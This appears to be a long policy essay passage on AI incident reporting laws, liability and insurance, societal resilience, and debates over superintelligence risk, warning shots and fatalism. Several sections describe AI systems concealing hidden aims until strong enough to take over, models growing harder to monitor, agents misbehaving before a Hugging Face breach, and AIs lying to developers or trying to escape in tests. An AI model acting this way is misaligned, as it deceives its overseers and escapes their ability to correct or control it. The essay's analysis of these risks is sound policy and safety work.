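Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the reporting deadline is counted from when the provider learns of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. It must also investigate the incident, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. The authorities then have seven days to act.

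Article 73, which covers incident reporting, has been delayed indirectly. The amended start dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* do not mention it, so it formally took effect in August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not start until December 2027. This suggests that companies have nothing to report under it before then. The law firm Pinsent Masons also lists incident reporting among the delayed duties. The Commission had to issue guidance by August 2025, but according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it published only a draft that September and had still not finished the final version in July 2026.

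SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with more efficient methods could build an equally capable model below that threshold and not have to report to the state. Both laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the New York definition requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

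An accidental overdose is none of these. Even if the dosing software ran on a frontier model and killed 60 patients, the model's developer would probably not have to report the deaths under either law unless it had lost control of the model or the model had deceived it. In the EU, the software's maker would report the deaths under the rules for medical devices, because Article 73 requires makers of such devices to report only violations of fundamental rights.

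California said that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the events the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the breach injured nobody. The law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks the governor should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, but say California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. That will be difficult if an event as serious as this one falls below the threshold.

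Congress may also override the states. A bipartisan draft bill, not yet introduced, would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### What aviation learned from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

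The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes names before sharing the contents. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person files a report within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA issues alerts when a report reveals a hazard.

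The TWA crash shows how a report about a near miss could have saved lives, but the number of lives reporting has saved since is harder to measure. A team of US officials and airlines used crash and incident data to choose safety measures, and says this work helped cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Aircraft and cockpit warning systems also improved over those years, so reporting accounts for only part of the reduction.

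The AI laws omit much of what made the aviation system useful. They mostly cover harm that has already happened, so a near miss like United's would usually go unreported. They also require companies to report, while many useful aviation reports come from individual pilots describing their own mistakes. New York exempts reports from its public records law. This could encourage companies to be frank, as confidentiality does for pilots, but other developers will learn nothing from the reports unless the state shares the lessons. California must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

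### Liability, insurance and the price of prevention

Liability can make prevention profitable. Suppose a fault in dosing software will injure ten patients a year, each entitled to $500,000 in compensation, and the maker can correct it for $1 million. If patients can sue successfully, correcting the fault saves the maker a net $4 million in the first year. If they can't, the correction costs $1 million and brings no direct financial return.

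Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company owns. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, ten times its cost. But a developer with $4 billion to lose would save just $2 million a year in expected payments, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive, if any insurer were willing to cover the full loss and charged careful developers less.

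Many insurers are moving to exclude AI-related losses from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI, which produces text and images, from general business liability policies. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. A business that relies on a chatbot may therefore have to pay for the chatbot's errors itself.

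Insurers have good reason to worry about correlated failures. Claims for one wrong dose a day arrive steadily, but claims for 10,000 wrong doses on a single day could bankrupt an insurer that had set aside only enough for an ordinary year.

Some insurers sell cover for AI failures. Since 2025 the start-up Armilla has offered policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for certain losses if an AI tool performs much worse than it did at the start. To buy such a policy, a company has to measure the tool's error rate, which is useful even if the company never makes a claim.

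Governments may have to share the risk of the largest losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people feared that insurers would stop covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to pay part of very large claims. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) sees a similar problem with AI and wants governments to settle liability and insurance before a major incident. However, an insurer that expects taxpayers to cover the worst losses has less reason to insist on precautions.

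Legislators are moving in different directions on liability. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California removed liability provisions from SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software as a product and makes its producer liable for defects without proof of negligence. Producers can generally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence will be hard to use for hallucinations, which developers have known about for years. But the victim must still prove that the software was defective, and a court may decide that users should expect a chatbot to be wrong sometimes.

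### Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Regulators, insurers and courts depend on information that developers hold. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

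OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An assessor inside the company could notice the kind of warning that OpenAI's staff did not act on before the Hugging Face breach. But these assessors have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. Examiners can legally order a bank to change its practices, whereas the assessors are there because the companies invited them, and can only report what they find. They do have more freedom to publish, since American bank examiners must usually keep their findings secret. The limits on publication matter most just before a release. If OpenAI asks assessors to delay publishing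 for a month and releases the model in the meantime, the public will learn of a danger only after being exposed to it.

### Preparing people and institutions for failures

Laws aimed at developers cannot stop every failure, so some researchers want to prepare the rest of society. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, was an early statement of this view. Bernardi's summary, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, compares AI to climate change, where governments cut emissions but also build flood defences.

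The paper divides preparation into three kinds, which the summary illustrates with AI-written emails that trick people into revealing their passwords. None of the three requires control over the model that wrote the emails. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use less likely, for example through enforcing laws against fraud. *Defence* stops the use from doing harm, through measures such as better spam filters. *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards, for example by compensating people who lose money.

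Jackson goes into more detail about who should prepare what.

| Who | Examples of preparation |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Keep some money in an account that no AI agent can reach; limit how long agents have access to personal data |
| Companies | Cap how fast agents can act; install off switches; plan how to keep working during an AI failure |
| Power, water and telecoms operators | Keep manual or older systems to fall back on |
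| Data centre operators | Be able to stop one AI system without closing the whole site |
| State and local governments | Have backup emergency communications; establish who may legally shut down the source of a failure |
| National governments | Investigate incidents; set rules for liability and insurance; educate the public |

Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but it is much less clear who has the legal authority to disconnect a data centre because an AI agent running there is disrupting the electricity grid. Jackson warns that, without preparation, officials might not work out in time what to switch off.

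Jackson bases the case for preparation partly on Perrow's theory and tells readers to assume that AI accidents are inevitable. Most of the measures in the table would be justified even if accidents were only a serious risk. Jackson deliberately leaves out the most extreme disasters and says the paper is not an argument against prevention.

Jackson does not estimate what all this would cost, but argues that it would pay for itself. In an illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI late but loses 5 per cent less to AI failures eventually overtakes the country that adopted it first. This happens because Jackson considers cases in which failures cost almost as much as the benefits of AI are worth. If AI brings benefits worth 100 a year and failures cost 96, a country gains 4. Cutting the cost of failures by 5 per cent raises the gain to 8.8, more than double. But if failures cost only 10,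 the same cut raises the gain from 90 to just 90.5. Preparation must also cost less than it saves, which is at most 4.8 a year in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has begun to fund some preparation. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced a programme in 2026 covering biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, and plans to spend $25 billion in the coming years on this programme and its health and disease work combined. Jackson puts American investment in advanced AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, more than a thousand times the initial grants.

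Some measures, such as a second bank account, are cheap, but others require spending every year on something people hope never to use. A hospital that wants to keep the ability to calculate doses by hand has to keep training pharmacists in a skill that software makes unnecessary on most days. This spending is easier to justify if it also helps in other emergencies. The pharmacists could also work through a power cut or a cyberattack, and better ventilation and protective equipment would help in a natural pandemic as well as one someone started with AI's help.

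### Who should pay for resilience

Critics of resilience object that it moves the burden from the developers who create a risk to the public. In the table above, almost every task falls to someone other than an AI developer. A hospital would pay for its backup procedures and a family would watch for scams, while the developer kept the revenue from the model that made these precautions necessary. Developers could also use other people's preparations as a reason to spend less on their own safeguards.

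Supporters reply that safeguards on one company's models cannot protect people from models that others release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy the model and cheaply remove many of its safeguards. Bernardi's summary adds that the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, so small groups or individuals may eventually be able to build dangerous models. No single government could supervise them all. Protections outside the model can work regardless of who built it. For example, a spam filter works whichever model wrote the email, and a hospital can switch to manual dosing before anyone knows whose software failed.

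The reply is convincing for models that no regulator can reach, but developers are still responsible for preventing harm by their own models. OpenAI, for instance, could have run its hacking tests with the controls it already used in ChatGPT. The people best placed to prepare also need not be the ones who pay. A government could tax AI companies to fund hospital backups and compensate victims, much as the United States taxes vaccines to compensate people injured by them. Such a tax would raise little from developers who give their models away and nothing from those abroad who ignore it, so taxpayers and the people at risk would have to cover the rest.

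## Failures that could not be undone, and the arguments they support

Backups and emergency plans help only if somebody survives to use them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argue that the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it. They conclude that the whole world should stop trying to build such an AI.

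### One attempt at superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares separate the time before an AI is able to kill everyone from the time after. Before that point, engineers can watch a system fail, work out why and try again. Once an AI has that ability, whatever keeps it from attacking people must already work, because an attack would succeed. Engineers therefore have to rely on methods they developed on AIs that lacked this ability.

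In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky compares this to launching a space probe. NASA engineers could correct the Viking 1 Mars lander's software by radio. In 1982, six years after it landed, they sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna. They never regained contact. NASA also lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe launched in 1992, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapour had probably leaked and built up during 11 months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes and knew the physics thoroughly, but no test on Earth could reproduce those 11 months.

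He makes a similar point about the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French planners had learned from the First World War, but they expected the Ardennes forest to delay an invasion by at least three days. In May 1940 German troops came through the forest, and France fell. The French army could lose many small battles without losing the war, but France had only one attempt at the war as a whole.

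Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn something from weaker AIs, but he objects that a weaker AI is in a different situation. If it reasons well, it knows that an attack on humanity would fail, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it expected to win. Similarly, a bank cannot find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars.

In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier essay, he wrote that none of the difficulties he listed would be impossible to overcome if people had 100 years and could keep retrying. But he thinks catastrophe is unavoidable if developers build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. He argues that they should turn the project down, as a good engineer would turn down any project far beyond current understanding.

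Yudkowsky's examples show that careful people can fail at a new task they get to try only once, but not how often they do. Viking 1 itself landed safely, on NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and Apollo 11 reached the Moon's surface on the first try. He explains such successes by saying that NASA understood its machines, whereas AI developers understand theirs about as well as alchemists understood chemistry. His argument therefore depends on this claim about understanding at least as much as on the number of attempts.

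### Whether gradual progress gives more chances

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, disputes the sharp line between before and after. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he argues that AI improves continuously and becomes superhuman at different skills at different times. He expects developers to release many generations of models, each a little more capable and with a little more freedom to act. If a tendency to pursue hidden aims is growing, he thinks people will see larger and larger failures long before one could kill everybody. He also expects society to have better AI to defend itself with.

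Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in AI development continuing. They argue that there is a wide range between a powerless agent and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through this range too, and say people can correct problems as this happens. They write that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept releasing them, finding faults and repairing them.

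Yudkowsky replied to Barak that moving gradually from one situation to another does not remove the need for methods that work in both. German battalions, for example, crossed the French border one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between arrivals. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point by arguing that someone who enslaves young dragons is in trouble when they mature, whether they grow up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about raising dragons, while there is a record of people making AI safer step by step.

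The disagreement is largely about whether an AI with hidden aims would reveal them while it was still weak. One commenter on Barak's essay distinguished two levels of ability, X, at which such AIs can reliably conceal their aims, and Y, at which they can take over. If Y is much higher than X, researchers can study only AIs below X, and their methods must then work on far more capable ones. If X is higher than Y, the AIs remain detectable until they are already dangerous, and people have a chance to act.

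Barak thinks successful concealment is unlikely because a model would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, and then wait for a later generation of models to act. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is some evidence for his view, since OpenAI's agents misbehaved openly enough for staff to notice weeks beforehand. But the UK AI Security Institute's finding that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor is evidence against it, because it suggests that developers may lose the ability to notice such misbehavior.

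According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks problems are especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do many more things, including hiding their actions. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

Gradual progress can lower the risk without removing it. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay that makes MIRI's case, guessed that three years of work on AIs near human level would make a takeover about three times less likely. That would cut a 30 per cent risk to 10 per cent, a large improvement, but 10 per cent is still far higher than regulators allow for any other technology. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed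 in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Without answers to these questions, the single-attempt argument shows that building a superintelligence would be risky, but not how risky.

### A proposed ban in the United States

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would turn the conclusion into law by banning superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Congress has not passed the bill.

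The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligence, according to its sponsors' summary. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Since an American law cannot stop developers in other countries, the bill would also commit the government to seeking international agreements.

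In its press release, Sanders's office cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason to act. It also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and accuses the companies of taking no meaningful steps to keep those promises. These reasons don't depend on the single-attempt argument, so someone who expects several survivable disasters could also support the bill.

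Deciding what the ban covers would be difficult. The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet that definition, although nobody thinks they could kill everyone. The definition also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear but much harder to test for safely.

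### The doomed climber

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI safety* (2025), an article in *Philosophical Studies*, that some safety measures may raise the expected harm from AI.

In one thought experiment, an onlooker watches a rock climber who is certain to fall before she finishes her climb. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but cannot prevent the fall. If she falls now, she may break a few bones, but from higher up she would probably die. An onlooker who is sure of all this should refuse to give her the chalk.

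They then apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

1. *Certain failure*: a safety failure will occur.
2. *Getting worse*: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. *Comparison*: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we do not.
4. *Common decency*: if we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

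It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The premises concern only what we should expect on average, so a later failure could still be less harmful than an earlier one, just as a high fall onto pillows can do less damage than a low fall onto spikes.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne exempt many ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments and labelling medicines with their names, because these do not make anything more dangerous later. The maximum dose in the hospital's dosing software is exempt for the same reason. Training that makes an AI agent more dependable is more like a climber's chalk when it leads companies to trust the agent with more power, such as control of their accounts.

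Even for training of this kind, the comparison premise needs evidence. It is true only if early accidents, or customers who refuse to buy, would hold back developers who lack a safety measure. If those developers would build equally powerful systems anyway, withholding the measure would not make the systems weaker and would probably make them fail more often.

### Optimists, mitigators and holists

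Optimists reject the first premise. They expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows, so a failure may never happen. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that making disasters rarer is not enough, because it delays the next one until AI is more powerful. They also give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve that quickly.

One reason is *bottlenecks*, the fallible people and devices that limit how reliable any safety measure can be. Another is the *perfection barrier*. Near-perfect safety requires very fine control, while almost any use of great power can do damage. Similarly, hitting the inner tenth of a dartboard's bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. The remaining reason is *equilibrium fluctuation*. More capable AI can also help with safety, but the balance between safety and danger will vary, and one bad period could be enough to cause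 disaster. A later disaster would be worse because AI would be more powerful, just as Lex Luthor would do more damage if he and Superman both kept getting stronger before Luthor first gained the upper hand.

These are good reasons to expect safety to be difficult, but they do not make failure certain, because safeguards with different weaknesses can back one another up and the risk may shrink fast enough over time.

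Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do not object to ordinary measures, such as developing antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI is about to spread. They doubt that mitigation can cope with the largest disasters, since it too depends on fallible people and devices. Repairing damage is also harder than causing it, and deaths cannot be reversed at all. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling them would take extraordinary precision.

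They add that mitigation might affect when failures happen. If it delays them, AI will be more powerful by then. Even if the average date stays the same, a wider spread of dates can raise the expected damage. Suppose the damage equals the square of the years before failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the expected damage is 125, the average of 25 and 225.

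Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on the size of each effect. If a safeguard halves the damage from any failure but the delay makes failures 20 per cent worse, the damage is still 60 per cent of the original. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne similarly concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a good idea, because although they would let the climber go higher, she could also grab them as she fell.

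Holists reply that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Some hope that a worse first failure will teach people more, as a broken ankle teaches a climber more than a bruise. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that their own argument applies again after each failure, and that organisations may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. Other holists think the benefits of advanced AI would outweigh even a final catastrophe. The three philosophers consider this a highly speculative gamble.

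Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne themselves provide the strongest example in favor of holism. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. You obviously should, even though the first attack would then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, because total deaths would fall from 432,000 to 430,000. They respond that the future of AI is less certain than in this example. A superintelligence might ignore us, or the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Preventing small disasters might also attract investment to AI and bring a final catastrophe sooner.

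All of this is possible, but it weakens their argument as well as the holists'. If so much depends on how people react to the first failure, the size of that failure is a poor guide to whether a safety measure does good.

### What happens if failure is not certain

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Suppose that an early failure is certain without safety work and kills 10,000 people, and that a later failure of a more powerful AI would kill a million. The table shows the expected deaths under different assumptions. In the first three rows, an early failure ends the danger.

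| Assumption | Without safety work | With safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work only delays a certain failure | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Safety work cuts the chance of a late failure to 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Safety work cuts it to 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| A late failure is 30% likely, with or without an early one | 310,000 | 300,000 |
| An early failure cuts the chance of a late one from 30% to 20% | 210,000 | 300,000 |

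If failure is certain, delaying it kills 100 times as many people. Safety work becomes worthwhile only when it brings the chance of a late failure below 1 per cent. A little doubt that failure is certain therefore does not defeat the argument, because even a 90 per cent chance of the late failure means 900,000 expected deaths, compared with 10,000 from an early one. If the late failure would kill all eight billion people, its probability would have to be below one in 800,000 for safety work to be worthwhile. In this sense, safety must improve faster than the danger grows.

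The first three rows favour the argument, though, because they assume that nothing happens after an early failure. Developers would more likely repair the fault and carry on. In the fourth row, withholding safety work adds 10,000 deaths and prevents none. The last row shows that the argument works only if the early failure frightens people into making the late one less likely. With these figures, the chance of the late failure must fall by more than one percentage point. Withholding safety measures is thus a bet on how governments and companies would respond to a disaster, and being certain that AI will fail does not show how they would respond.

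Stopping development is also a safety measure, and the comparison premise is false for it because an AI that nobody makes more powerful will not be more powerful when it fails. The onlooker can ask the climber to come down while she is only four feet up, and the premise that she is certain to fall assumes that she keeps climbing. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne mention a ban on certain AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Their argument gives a reason to withhold other safety measures only if nobody can stop development.

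### Accidents that might lead to a ban

A *warning shot* is a limited incident that alerts people to a greater danger and may prompt them to act. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) considers how such incidents might save humanity. It describes four ways to survive the next few thousand years: scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, powerful AIs do not have the goal of destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable the ones that do.

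They estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has an even chance of success, the chance of destruction is 0.5 to the fourth power, or 6.25 per cent. If each is 90 per cent likely to succeed, it is one in 10,000.

Svarc (2025) replies in *Defending Alignment* that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne fail to show that powerful AIs would enter destructive conflict with humanity, since countries also have conflicting goals but rarely destroy one another. They answer that countries deter one another because their power is comparable, and that humans might be unable to deter a superintelligence. Leonard Dung points out that humanity might survive in some way not on their list, for example if well-behaved AIs restrained the others, so their method gives an upper limit on the risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and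 Hawthorne agree in principle but doubt that they have missed much.

Accidents matter most for the second way to survive, a ban. Each country and company expects to gain from AI while everyone shares the risk, so none wants to stop alone. A shocking accident could convince them all of the danger at once and suggest what to ban. In what Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the Crucial Scenario, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development. Some years later, a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

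They conclude that preventing accidents has a hidden drawback, because it can make a ban less likely. They recommend "accident leveraging", working to ensure that an accident or near miss leads to a ban. They also suggest that people who favour this approach may prefer laws that punish companies after an accident to laws that require a licence before release, since licences prevent more accidents. In their reply to critics, they stress that they do not support causing accidents or standing by when someone could prevent one.

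The Crucial Scenario shows why that restriction is important. Suppose the city has 100,000 inhabitants and the later disaster would kill eight billion people. On a simple count of expected deaths, letting the city burn would be justified if it lowered the chance of the later disaster by more than one in 80,000. Nobody can measure a political effect that small, or even tell whether it would lower the risk, since the city's destruction might instead lead governments to race for military AI. This calculation is therefore a poor reason to withhold a safeguard and let 100,000 people die.

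### What past disasters changed

Earlier disasters offer mixed evidence that accidents stop a technology's development. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that the Hindenburg fire ended the development of airships, though long-range aeroplanes would probably have replaced them anyway. They also say that no American nuclear power plant has been built from scratch since the accident at Three Mile Island, which injured nobody. That is true only of entirely new sites, since two new reactors at the existing Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024. The accident also worsened a decline that had already begun, as American utilities cancelled reactors because of rising costs and weaker demand for electricity.

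Far deadlier harms have not led to bans. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills several million, but people value driving and cheap energy, and the deaths are spread over many places and days. Even the successful bans have lasted only decades, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne acknowledge, while a ban on superintelligence might have to last for thousands of years.

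Before the COVID-19 pandemic, biosecurity experts warned about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, some of which makes viruses deadlier or more infectious. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that even a small chance that one did should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest experiments. By August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding these experiments, but there was little or no international coordination.

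A shock can also produce the wrong response. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States responded by also overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated. Some American officials already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares think a small AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government were already prepared to propose one.

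Warnings work best when people understand what went wrong. A fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts in 1967. Engineers traced it to a probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and NASA later completed six of its seven attempted Moon landings. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an AI misbehaves, developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

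### Why nobody can count on a survivable warning

Small accidents are likely, but too minor to cause a ban. An accident that killed half of humanity would surely cause one, but it is much less likely and could easily be worse. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that, for an accident to lead to a ban, people must clearly see that AI caused it and that no simple change to the system would have prevented it. The breach of Hugging Face met the first condition but not the second, because OpenAI could point to a list of things to correct. The breach also injured nobody. It gave supporters of the Sanders bill an argument, but it has not produced a ban.

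The most dangerous AI may give no warning. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to avoid clumsy attacks that people could survive, so any survivable disaster would probably involve a weaker system. People could then blame something other than the AI. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, AI companies might blame the terrorist and say the world needed better AI to defend itself. People also get used to warnings. Around 2010, some expected the world to pay attention if an AI lied to its developers or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in tests, and the response has been mild.

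According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a useful warning must be an event that could plausibly happen, and it must come early enough for people to respond. It must also be striking and sudden, because people can fail to notice a danger that grows slowly. Some harms from AI may give no such warning. In a reply to *AI Survival Stories*, Kate Vredenburgh discusses risks that build up over time, as in a financial crisis. As Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne summarise the difficulty, no single development would raise the danger dramatically, so there would be no obvious point at which to stop.

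In another published reply, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that mass unemployment caused by AI could serve as the warning, and that rapid automation might therefore make a ban more likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt this. The Luddites failed to stop textile machines in nineteenth-century England. The one lasting success against automation that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne found was New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own petrol, a poor model for a worldwide agreement. Unemployed workers in the United States have little influence on Chinese policy, and the more an economy depends on AI, the harder AI is to give up.

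A plan that relies on a warning shot works only if the warning comes in time and governments respond effectively. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a large but survivable accident comes before any fatal one, and a 20 per cent chance that governments respond to it with an effective ban, the plan has a 10 per cent chance of working.

Preparation could improve the second of those chances. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* recommends that people decide how they would respond before panic and self-interest can influence them. For instance, a government could commit now to halting the training of more capable models if an AI copies itself outside its developer's control, until investigators have found the cause. Such a rule would also apply to a near miss, so nobody would have to be hurt before it took effect.

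## Whether expecting harm weakens the effort to prevent it

People prepare for a danger only if they believe their actions can change what happens. Someone who keeps hearing that AI will cause harm might conclude that precautions are a waste of money. Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does, and philosophers were arguing about its effect on action more than 2,000 years ago.

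### The patient and the doctor

Cicero, in *De Fato* ("On Fate"), written in 44 BC, discusses what Greek philosophers called the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would spend their life doing nothing:

1. If it is your fate to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
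3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument works just as well without fate, as long as "you will recover" has always been either true or false.

Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He pointed out that some events depend on others. The athlete Milo cannot compete at Olympia without an opponent, so it is absurd to say he will compete whether or not anyone faces him. In the same way, you may recover *because* you call the doctor. The call is then as much a part of your fate as the recovery, and the first premise is false.

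Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, thought this reply was too hasty. He argued that if earlier causes determine everything, nothing is in our power, including the decision to call a doctor. This is a serious objection to Chrysippus's view of fate, but it does not make the idle argument sound, because calling a doctor can save your life even if you could not have done otherwise. A hospital can therefore decide whether to check doses without settling whether people have free will.

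Saying "AI will cause harm anyway" is a mistake if "anyway" means "whether or not anyone takes precautions". Even when some harm is almost certain, the amount can still depend on what people do. For example, we can safely predict that dosing software will hurt somebody whether it injures 100 patients a year or 10.

People sometimes treat a prediction as binding. In experiments reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), some participants acted as if an AI's earlier prediction had settled their choice, although they were free to pick an option that paid more.

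A forecast becomes an excuse when the forecaster could change the outcome but cites the forecast as a reason not to. An insurer who predicts that a piece of software will cause ten injuries can do little about them, but the software's maker can prevent some, so the maker's prediction is partly about its own conduct. The same is true of Sam Altman's expectation that AI will do serious harm. What people do with a forecast is a better guide to whether it is an excuse than how they word it. A hospital that expects wrong doses is planning if it stocks antidotes, and making excuses if it answers every complaint with "no system is perfect."

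### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

AI companies make a more defensible version of the idle argument when they say that a rival would build the same technology if they stopped. This may be true, because one company's choice may make no difference to the outcome.

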